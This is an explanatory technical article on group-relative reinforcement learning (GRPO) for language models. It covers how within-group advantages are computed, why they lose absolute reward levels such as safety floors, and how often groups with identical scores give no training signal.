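# What purely relative within-group rewards can and cannot teach a language model

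## Training a language model by comparing its own answers

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training large language models. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program scores each answer. The program then adjusts the model to make answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. Developers of open models have since used GRPO widely, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

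These methods judge an answer by comparing it with the same model's other answers to the same prompt, not with a fixed standard. This seems to matter more when developers want a floor than when the task is a mathematics problem. A floor is a fixed minimum, such as "not harmful" or "not knowingly false", that an answer must meet regardless of the other answers.

### One training step

A language model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, and it may solve a given problem on one attempt in four. Researchers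 call the distribution a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x. Training changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities.

One step of group-relative training runs as follows.

1. The program takes a batch of prompts and samples G answers to each from the current model. The G answers to one prompt form a group.
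2. It gives each answer a reward, a single number.
3. Within each group it turns the rewards into advantages. An answer's advantage is a number that fixes how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes that answer's probability.
4. It adjusts the parameters accordingly, and the next step begins with the changed model.

Wolfe's *GRPO++* distinguishes two main kinds of training solely by where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a fixed rule, such as a program that compares the final number with the known solution or runs code against tests. A third source, a language model acting as judge, has become common for tasks that no rule can check. For such tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the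 conventional reward model with the model under training, which grades answers using rubrics.

### From rewards to probabilities

The fourth step is meant to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the answers the model might give. A checker that returns 1 or 0 has no slope, so the program cannot work out how to adjust an answer's text slightly to raise its reward. Instead, it can change how often the model gives each answer.

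For any answer, the program can compute the direction in which to move the parameters so that the answer's log-probability rises fastest. This direction, the gradient of the log-probability, is the answer's *score* in the statistician's sense of the word, which has nothing to do with the mark a checker gives. The policy gradient, the formula at the root of all these methods, combines scores and rewards:

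∇ E[R(y)] = E[ (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The left side is the direction that raises the expected reward. The right side shows how to estimate it by sampling answers, weighting each answer's score by its reward minus a number b, and averaging. We call b the baseline and R(y) − b the advantage.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so raising some lowers others, and the gradients of their log-probabilities have a probability-weighted average of zero. The baseline multiplies these gradients, so its contribution also averages to zero, provided b does not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from.

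Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and their rewards are 101 and 100. One parameter controls the odds, so that the first answer's score (the derivative of its log-probability) is +0.5 and the second's is −0.5. Without a baseline, a single draw gives an estimate of either +50.5 or −50. These average to the correct value, 0.25, but the noise shrinks to that size only after averaging about 40,000 draws. With b = 100.5, every draw gives exactly 0.25.

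A useful baseline is therefore close to the model's expected reward on that prompt. This value differs between prompts and changes as the model improves, and the trainer has to estimate it.

### From the critic to the group mean

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, became the usual algorithm for training on human feedback. It estimates the baseline with a second network, called the critic or value model, which predicts the remaining reward from the prompt and the answer so far. The critic is trained alongside the language model.

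*DeepSeekMath* gave two reasons for removing the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the language model itself, so it adds heavily to the memory and computation needed for training. It is also hard to train well, because it should be accurate at every token but the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If a model solves a problem in two tries out of eight, 0.25 is a reasonable estimate of its expected reward, and it comes from answers the program had to sample anyway.

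DeepSeek first tested GRPO on a model with seven billion parameters, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on a test of school word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. The rewards came from a trained reward model rather than a rule that checked the answers. The method became well known a year later, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to that model's success.

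For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO sets the advantage of answer i to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and gives every token of the answer this same number. This is the standardised advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed dropping the division, because it gives some prompts more weight than others. Their version, Dr. GRPO, uses the mean-centred advantage, rᵢ minus the group mean and nothing more. Both forms are in use. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the mean-centred one and describes this as recent practice.

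A careful reader may object that the group mean includes the answer's own reward, so that the baseline does depend on the answer after all. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for the mean-centred form this does no harm. Take as baseline the average of the *other* G − 1 rewards, which satisfies the condition (researchers call this the leave-one-out baseline). A line of algebra then gives

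rᵢ − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the others)

The two advantages differ only by a constant factor, 7/8 in a group of eight, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

GRPO also includes clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping, which comes from PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once an update has moved it more than a set fraction in the intended direction. The KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself, and applies regardless of the rewards. Many developers now omit the penalty when a rule supplies the reward. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, whereas a rule stays accurate however far the model drifts.

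### A group of eight

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and the checker marks two answers correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

| Answers | Reward | Mean-centred advantage | Standardised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages in a group always sum to zero. In this group of eight, the two correct answers each have an advantage of +0.75 and the six wrong ones each have −0.25, so each correct answer carries three times the weight of each wrong one. If six of the eight had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. A correct answer with the same reward of 1 therefore gets a third of the push when six answers are correct instead of two. If all eight had earned the same reward, every advantage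 would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group's rewards.

### Who trains this way now

Group comparison is still the usual way to train reasoning in open models, whose makers publish their methods. Wolfe calls GRPO the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for these models. In July 2026, Bay and Yearick called it the workhorse of training with verifiable rewards and gave 8 or 16 answers as the conventional group size.

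Two large model reports from 2026 describe training specialist models with GRPO or a variant of it. *DeepSeek-V4* uses GRPO to train a set of specialists, each for one domain such as mathematics or coding, with settings close to those of its developers' earlier work. It replaces the later stage, in which a single model had learned from mixed rewards. A student model now writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of more than ten specialists, so the final model gets much of the effect of group comparison indirectly. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) describes specialist teachers for medical tasks that learned from a leave-one-out variant of GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the mean and standard deviation of the other answers' rewards. This variant keeps both clipping and a KL penalty.

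The move away from groups comes from work on agents, models that carry out long tasks with many actions. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models but returned to PPO and a critic for GLM-5.2. The tasks were so long that the team split single attempts into pieces, and pieces of different attempts are hard to average.

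A second difficulty is that a group is complete only when its last attempt has finished, and a few attempts run far longer than the rest. This conflicts with much agent training, which is asynchronous, updating the model as attempts come in without waiting for the slowest. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposed one attempt per prompt, with a carefully trained critic to supply the baseline. In its experiments, the method ran stably for about a thousand steps and consistently outperformed an improved version of GRPO.

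That result does not hold for every kind of task. *Li²SAO* (2026) compared GRPO with a lighter reproduction of the single-attempt method that lacked the original's specially pretrained critic. GRPO did better on reasoning problems with a single reply, while the critic-based method did better on agent tasks with many turns. The critic-based method also lagged well behind early in training, while its critic was still poor. *Li²SAO* therefore began with group-relative advantages and switched to the critic once the critic had learned enough. So critics are becoming competitive again on long attempts, while group comparison still does well on short attempts that are easy to check. These results don't show which methods the closed laboratories use.

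### Two senses of "relative"

The word "relative" covers two different arrangements in this literature, and they fail in different ways.

Usually, the rewards are absolute and only the advantages are relative. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes the training rule as converting "absolute rewards" into "relative advantages" within each group. For example, a checker that marks answers to a sum scores each one separately, so an answer's reward stays the same if the other seven in its group are replaced, though its advantage may change.

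In the other arrangement, a judge model sees all the answers in the group side by side and ranks them, and each answer's rank becomes its reward. An answer's reward may therefore change if the other seven answers are replaced. If all eight answers are bad, a checker that scores each one separately gives them all zero, and the group provides no training signal. A judge that must rank them still puts one first, and training then makes that answer more likely.

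Reward models fall between the two arrangements. A reward model scores each answer by itself, as in the first, but developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same question. This training fixes only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) note this about their own reward model in *OR ELSE*, and they read its scores only in comparison with one another and do not treat a positive score as a pass. *DeepSeekMath* counted the training on comparisons in GRPO's favour, because GRPO also compares answers to the same question. The two are well matched for ranking answers, but they are less suited to enforcing a minimum standard, because neither the reward model nor the advantage contains a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

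A rule-based checker marks each of the eight answers right or wrong, and the training program subtracts the average mark from each one before updating the model. A ranking judge only orders the answers, without marking any of them right or wrong. In both cases, the updates to the model's parameters depend on how its answers compared with one another. What can a model learn if training conveys only which of its answers were better?

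## What the comparison keeps and what it discards

Subtracting the group mean removes whatever the rewards in a group have in common. If a checker adds the same constant to every reward, the mean rises by that constant and every advantage stays as it was. Both the mean-centred and the standardised advantage have this property, called shift invariance. The standardised advantage is also scale-invariant. Multiplying every reward by a positive number a multiplies the differences from the mean by a, and the standard deviation too, so the two factors cancel. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with several reward functions at once, proves both properties together:

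((a·rᵢ + c) − (a·mean + c)) / (a·standard deviation) = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

*ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that inspect very large images, proves that the numbers a and c may differ from group to group. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirmed the invariance in an experiment on stored groups of answers, where shifting and rescaling the rewards did not systematically change the update.

Suppose a judge scores the safety of four answers from 0 to 1, and the developer regards 0.8 as the lowest acceptable score.

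| Safety scores | Mean-centred advantages | Standardised advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | −0.075, −0.025, +0.025, +0.075 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | −0.075, −0.025, +0.025, +0.075 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 | −0.0015, −0.0005, +0.0005, +0.0015 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

All four answers in the top row are unacceptable and all four in the row below are acceptable, yet the two groups have identical advantages, so no calculation on the advantages can recover the developer's 0.8. The scores in the bottom row differ by thousandths, which may be only noise in the judge, but standardisation gives them the same advantages as scores that differ by fifty times as much.

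Standardisation therefore keeps the order of the answers and the relative spacing of their rewards. In a group of two, only the sign of the difference remains, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) put it in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. Mean-centring alone would give advantages of ±0.4 for the first pair and ±0.005 for the second.

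Scale invariance can prevent a developer from limiting the influence of one part of the reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that earn a small bonus at each step, based on their own predictions, on top of the reward for completing the task. If every attempt in a group fails, the bonus may be the main difference between their rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the small coefficient on the bonus, so the bonus produces full-sized advantages. This holds until the differences become almost as small as the constant (10⁻⁶ in that software) that the program adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

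However, the invariance applies to the total reward, not to its parts. Suppose one answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0 and 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9. Doubling the safety scores makes them 1.4 and 1.8, which reverses the order. So a developer can still decide how much safety counts relative to correctness. *MO-GRPO* deliberately removes this control by standardising each reward function separately before adding them, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

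A floor also survives if the checker builds it into the reward, giving 1 to answers that meet the standard and 0 to the rest. In a mixed group, meaning one with at least two different rewards, every passing answer then has a positive advantage and every failing answer a negative one. The standard disappears only when all the answers pass or all fail. Every advantage in such a silent group is zero. (The standardised formula gives zero divided by zero here, and trainers set the advantage to zero by convention, as Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, note.)

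### The objective has no level either

The reward's level is also missing from the true gradient, so its loss is not specific to the group comparison. If the reward for every possible answer to a prompt rose by 0.80, the expected reward would rise by 0.80 whatever the model's parameters were, and the direction that raises it fastest would not change. A trainer with unlimited samples and a perfect critic would therefore treat the two safety cases the same way, provided the 0.80 difference held for every answer the model might give and not just the four it sampled.

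Replacing GRPO with PPO would therefore not help a developer whose model gives uniformly poor answers. The loss of scale, by contrast, comes only from standardisation, because multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the true gradient ten times as long.

### Why silent groups do not bias the average

A silent group, in which every answer receives the same reward, contributes nothing to the update, so mean-centred training ignores problems on which the model always fails. For ordinary rewards, which depend only on the prompt and the answer, this does not bias the direction of the average update. Averaged over all the groups the model might produce, including silent ones, the mean-centred update equals the true gradient times (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states this factor explicitly.

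The proof starts from Bay and Yearick's leave-one-out identity, by which the mean-centred advantage is (G − 1)/G times (rᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the average reward of the other answers. The score of answer i, sᵢ, is the gradient of its log-probability. Because the program samples the answers independently, bᵢ is independent of answer i, and the average of bᵢsᵢ is the average of bᵢ times the average of sᵢ. The average score is zero, so the average of (rᵢ − bᵢ)sᵢ equals the average of rᵢsᵢ, which is the true gradient. The mean-centred advantage therefore gives (G − 1)/G times the true gradient on average.

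The proof includes silent groups, which count as zeros in the average, and the average is still correct. If all groups are the same size, the factor is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change the prompts' relative weights.

The zero is exactly right for the prompt itself if every possible answer would earn the same reward c. The expected reward would then be c for every setting of the parameters, so its gradient would be zero.

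More often a group is silent by chance. The model might solve the problem one time in ten, and none of the eight answers happened to be correct. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the update in a way that makes this case clearer. The leave-one-out update is the average, over all pairs of answers in the group, of

½ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

A pair of answers with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. In a group of eight with two correct answers, 12 of the 28 pairs match a correct answer with a wrong one, and these produce the whole update. The other 16 contribute zero. In a silent group, where every answer gets the same reward, all 28 pairs contribute zero. Almost every group contains some equal pairs, and when a group is silent, the prompt's entire gradient comes from unequal pairs in other groups sampled from it.

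Averaged over all groups, the group mean equals the success rate p, the probability that the current model's answer earns the reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the group mean tends to overestimate p on hard prompts, but this result covers only mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. With p = 0.1 and eight answers per group, about 43% of groups are all wrong and have a mean of 0. The mixed groups have an average mean of 0.176, and the average over all groups is 0.1.

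Some trainers discard silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, and draw replacements. Under mean-centring, if 57% of a prompt's groups are mixed, this multiplies the prompt's average update by 1/0.57, or about 1.75, without changing its direction. Discarding silent groups therefore changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, but does not push the model towards different answers.

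An estimate that is right on average can still be very noisy. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1 in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, so a training run that visits the problem ten times will probably get nothing from it. Zhou and colleagues show that noise matters less in large groups. As the group size G grows, the error of the group-mean estimate approaches that of an ideal method that knows the model's true expected reward on each prompt. The extra error from estimating the baseline shrinks as 1/G², while the main error shrinks only as 1/G.

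The result applies to the mean-centred update while the answers still come from the current model and clipping has not yet taken effect. It does not hold when rewards are standardised, mainly because standardising changes how much prompts of different difficulty count.

### When the reward depends on the other answers

The proof also assumes that the other answers' rewards are independent of the answer being scored. Some developers now add a reward for variety, which is higher when an answer differs from the rest of its group. Each answer then affects the others' rewards, so subtracting the group mean does more than reduce noise.

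Gao and colleagues worked out that the gradient of the group's average reward gives an answer's effect on the other answers' rewards a weight of +1, while the mean-centred update gives it a weight of −1/(G − 1), where G is the group size. The update therefore penalises an answer for raising the others' rewards. For example, let the reward be quality times (1 + 2d), where d is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers of quality 0.8 each earn 2.4, and two copies of one such answer each earn 0.8. The developer wants the model to prefer the different answers, but the advantages are zero in both cases because the two rewards are equal. A bonus based on differences between pairs loses all its weight in groups of two, but keeps a third of it in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

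In one test, a nine-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions. GRPO with two answers per question made the model concentrate on the majority view, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected estimator, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

The proof also does not cover rewards from a ranking judge. If an answer's reward is the share of other answers in its group that it beats, the rewards in a group always have the same total, so no change to the model can raise the group's average reward, and the gradient of that average is zero. Mean-centred training still pushes the model towards the winning answers. This may be useful, depending on what the judge prefers, but it does not maximise a score that the model could raise.

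### What a fixed baseline gets from failures

Even if silent groups do no harm on average, they take as much compute to generate as any others. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to use them in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* by dropping the group mean. Their rule gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Apart from a factor of two in the step size, this is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the reward, and it makes every answer in an all-wrong group less likely.

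To find what that push achieves, take the average score of a failed answer. A wrong answer y makes up a share π(y)/(1 − p) of all failures, and multiplying π(y) by the gradient of its logarithm gives the gradient of π(y). The probabilities of all the wrong answers add up to 1 − p. Hence

average score of a failed answer = ∇(1 − p)/(1 − p) = −∇p/(1 − p)

Pushing against this direction raises p, so an all-wrong group holds usable information on average, as long as small changes in the parameters affect p. Nie and colleagues show that the push from such groups points towards a higher chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds. If small changes don't affect p, perhaps because the model has practically no way of reaching the solution, the average push is zero, and each individual push still changes the parameters but adds only noise.

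The same calculation for a correct answer gives an average score of +∇p/p. One success therefore carries (1 − p)/p times as much signal as one failure, or nine times as much when p is 0.1, but failures are also (1 − p)/p times as common as successes. With any fixed baseline b, successes contribute (1 − b)∇p to the average update and failures contribute b∇p. The total is always ∇p, so the baseline affects only how it is split between successes and failures.

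The two methods can be compared on a model with a single parameter θ, which answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Let p be 0.1. A correct answer then has a score of 1 − p = 0.9, and a wrong one has a score of −p = −0.1. The true gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.09. The program draws answers in groups of two, and each step is the average of advantage times score over the group.

| Group | Probability | Step with baseline 0.5 | Step with group mean |
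|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.81 | +0.05 | 0 |
| One of each | 0.18 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both correct | 0.01 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Average over all groups | | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The fixed baseline gives an average step of 0.09. All-wrong groups contribute 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0405 of this, mixed groups 0.045 and all-correct groups 0.0045. Mean-centring gives an average step of 0.045, all of it from mixed groups. This is half the true gradient, because mean-centring scales the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, and here G = 2.

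Doubling the step size for mean-centring makes the averages equal, but its steps are still noisier. They are zero in 82% of groups and move the parameter by 0.5 in the other 18%, so their variance is about five times that of the fixed baseline. The fixed baseline looks clearly better here, but the example exaggerates its advantage because there is only one parameter, so making failure less likely automatically makes success more likely.

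### Why ruling out one answer teaches little

Real models can fail in many ways, and penalising one failure can make another more likely. Suppose a prompt has one right answer with probability 0.01 and two wrong ones, A with 0.59 and B with 0.40, and that each answer has its own logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability). For a small step, penalising A raises the right answer's probability by 0.0009 times the step size. Penalising B lowers it by 0.0010 times the step size, because the freed probability goes to A. Averaged over failures by how often they occur, the gain is 0.00015 times the step size. Rewarding the right answer once gains 0.015 times the step size, which is 99 times as much.

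Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derived how penalising a single sampled token changes the logits. The token's own logit falls and the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so tokens that were already more likely gain more of the freed probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability and one of them is penalised, most of the probability it loses goes to the others in that set. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), penalising a token other than the most likely one can shift probability towards the most likely one, as with answer B.

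When answers are hundreds of tokens long, penalizing one wrong answer leaves most of the other wrong answers untouched. The penalty moves probability away from that answer but, unlike a reward for a correct answer, doesn't indicate where the probability should go. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning mainly from failures but acknowledges this difficulty, describing an all-failed group as giving "no grounded direction" for the probability to move.

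Penalising a whole answer also penalises its correct parts. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) identified the tokens in wrong solutions whose penalties most reduced the likelihood of correct ones. Many were logically correct steps or terms that correct solutions also needed, such as "odd" and "prime" in a problem about numbers.

Some wrong answers are more useful for training than others. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) derives a training rule from maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model to data, and finds a legitimate, though usually small, extra term for wrong answers. The penalty depends on how confident the model was in each answer, so the rule no longer treats all answers in an all-wrong group the same. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked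 for plausible errors by hiding the part of an image that a question depended on. They kept only wrong answers that the model might also have given with the full image, because they thought arbitrary errors teach less.

Experiments on learning from failures have produced conflicting results, and the formula for the average score helps explain why. Zhu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model only on its wrong answers. Its accuracy with one attempt on the MATH test of competition problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% reached with GRPO, which used both right and wrong answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.9%, the same as before this training, while the model trained with GRPO solved 95.5%.

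So failures alone can teach a good deal, but this model was already fairly strong. On a problem it solves 63% of the time, one failure carries about 1.7 times the average signal of one success, and when the model stops giving a particular wrong answer, it will probably give a right one instead. All-wrong groups come mostly from problems the model rarely solves, where a failure carries the least signal, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of those groups.

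Nie and colleagues tested their fixed baseline on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a nine-billion-parameter model and groups of four answers. Averaged over seven runs of 200 steps, it reached 73.8% accuracy, against 28.4% for a standardised group-mean method. The model scored 25.5% before training. The difference in average update size is too small to explain this gap, since at a success rate of 0.25 the team calculated coefficients of 2.0 for the fixed baseline and 1.425 for the group-mean method. They credit the gain to the signal from groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

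A more ordinary explanation may be that many failures shared a cause that was easy to correct, such as reaching the token limit or putting the answer in the wrong format. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens. The untrained model scored 25.5% when it always chose the likeliest token, but 81.4% on a sample of 200 questions when it drew tokens at random and could write up to 512, so it evidently could already solve most of these problems. When failures share such a cause, penalising them works well because moving the model away from one also moves it away from many others.

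In groups of eight, the fixed baseline's advantage over the group mean shrank to 4.1 percentage points (85.8% against 81.7%). On a harder set of mathematics problems, also in groups of eight, the fixed baseline did slightly worse than the group mean (29.3% against 32.3%), though with only three runs each. The weakest model tested, with two billion parameters, did not improve at all with the fixed baseline.

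Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nie and colleagues. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that GRPO's main advantage came from discarding prompts on which every answer was wrong. A simple method that trained only on correct answers was competitive with GRPO and PPO. Their proposed method also drops all-correct groups, which they report makes training more stable. It seems likely that both teams are right about their own settings. An all-wrong group is worth using if the failures share a cause that training can remove, but if they come from many unrelated mistakes, the average signal is so weak that the noise from penalising them can easily outweigh it.

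## How often every answer in a group gets the same score

For right-or-wrong rewards, the chance of a silent group depends only on the success rate p and the group size G. The program samples the answers independently, so all G are correct with probability p^G and all G are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Adding the two gives

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
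|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 0.95 leaves the same share of groups without a learning signal as a rate of 0.05. If a model answers a prompt unsafely one time in a hundred, 92% of groups of eight contain no unsafe answer.

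In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculated the success rate below which most groups contain only answers with the same score. It is 15.9% for groups of four, 8.3% for eight, 4.2% for sixteen and 2.1% for thirty-two, so doubling the group size roughly halves it. In groups of two, both answers get the same score at least half the time, even at a success rate of 50%.

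### What larger groups buy

Bay and Yearick turned the effect of group size into a rule for choosing G. They start from a mixed group with k correct answers and standardised advantages. The update from such a group equals

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average score of the correct answers − average score of the wrong ones)

where "score" again means the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is zero for a silent group and largest for an even split. Bay and Yearick averaged it over all the groups a prompt might produce and compared the result with its limit for very large groups, √(p(1 − p)). A group of size G achieves a fraction of that limit equal to roughly

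1 − 1 / (8Gp(1 − p))

The approximation is poor for small groups on very hard or very easy prompts, where all the answers often get the same score, so the table lists exact group sizes for those prompts.

| Success rate p | G for 90% of the limit | G for 95% | G for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

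A conventional group of eight achieves 93% of the limit at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05.

This rule holds for the standardised update. With mean-centring alone, the update from a group of eight answers is on average 7/8 of the true gradient, whether the prompt is easy or hard. The shortfall at p = 0.05 therefore comes from standardisation, which gives hard prompts less weight in small groups than in large ones.

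The model has to write every extra answer, so the computation needed to generate answers for a prompt grows roughly in proportion to G. Going from 8 answers to 69 takes nearly nine times as much. When the total number of answers is fixed, part of the drop in same-score groups comes only from dividing the answers into fewer, larger groups. For example, 64 answers to prompts with p = 0.05 contain 3.2 successes on average, however they are grouped. In a single group of 64, every answer gets the same score 4% of the time. With eight groups of eight on different prompts, this happens in 66% of the groups, but an average of 2.7 groups are mixed, and those contain practically all the successes. (A success is wasted only if the other seven answers are correct too.) The larger group gives a steadier baseline and a dependable signal on one prompt, but it uses answers that could have covered seven other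 prompts.

Group size can still matter a lot in practice. The group-mean method that Nie and colleagues tested barely improved the model with groups of four but improved it greatly with groups of eight. The larger-group runs also combined twice as many passes into each update and cut answers off at 192 tokens instead of 256, so group size was not the only change.

### Why the average success rate understates silence

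The formula should be applied to each prompt's success rate and the results averaged, because applying it to the model's average success rate on the training set can give a very different answer. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.05 and half have 0.95. In groups of eight, every answer gets the same score 66% of the time for both kinds of prompt, so the overall rate is also 66%. The average success rate is 0.5, for which the formula gives only 0.8%.

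Nie and colleagues proved that the silence rate of a training set is never below the formula's value at the average success rate. The two are equal only if every prompt is equally hard. The proof uses the fact that the formula is convex in p, since its second derivative, G(G − 1)(p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)), is never negative. For a convex curve, the average of the heights at several points is at least the height at the average point (Jensen's inequality).

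In one of their runs with groups of four, they logged 800 groups. All the answers were wrong in 55% of the groups and all were correct in 14.5%, so every answer got the same score in 69% of them. The formula gives 32% if the success rate is 25% on every problem, which is about what the model scored before training. For groups of two they report 90%, but they seem to have calculated this by putting rough estimates of each problem's success rate back into the formula. The shares they give, 57.5% of problems with no correct answer and 22.5% with only correct ones, add up to 80%.

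In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) found a much larger gap. Xin sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems ranging from school word problems to advanced ones, and marked them with four rule-based checkers. All eight answers got the same score in 65% to 67% of the groups, depending on the checker. The average reward was about 0.26, and at that average the formula gives only 9% to 10% of groups.

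Xin also found that a checker's mistakes cluster within groups. For estimating the checker's error rate, eight answers to one problem gave about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. Differences in difficulty between problems could produce the extra groups with identical scores even if the checker were perfect, so Xin does not attribute them to clustered mistakes.

The two explanations overlap. A rule-based checker marks each answer by its text alone, and the eight answers are independent draws. The formula is therefore exact for any one prompt, even if the checker makes mistakes, as long as p is the rate at which the checker rewards answers and not the rate at which they are correct. The checker's mistakes can make identical scores more common only by moving p closer to 0 or 1 for some prompts. For example, if a checker cannot read intervals, p is zero for every problem on which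 the model always writes its answer as one. The whole gap is therefore an effect of convexity, though some of the spread between prompts may come from the checker.

### Measured rates

The broadest estimate comes from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. Its makers recorded how many times Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to each problem separately and averaged the results.

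| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups on Big-Math | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula works well once each problem has its own success rate. Sampling sixteen times as many answers per problem reduced the share of groups with identical scores from 59%, but only to 17%. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and solved another 7.2% every time, and Bay and Yearick count these 11.2% as producing identical scores at any group size. That is probably too pessimistic, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Some of these problems would therefore yield a success if the model made more attempts.

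Those figures describe a fixed model. For models in training, *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that every answer got the same score in 28% to 45% of groups. The researchers trained six Qwen2.5 models, with half a billion to 14 billion parameters, on 500 competition problems with eight answers per group. The rate was highest for the smallest model and lowest for the largest.

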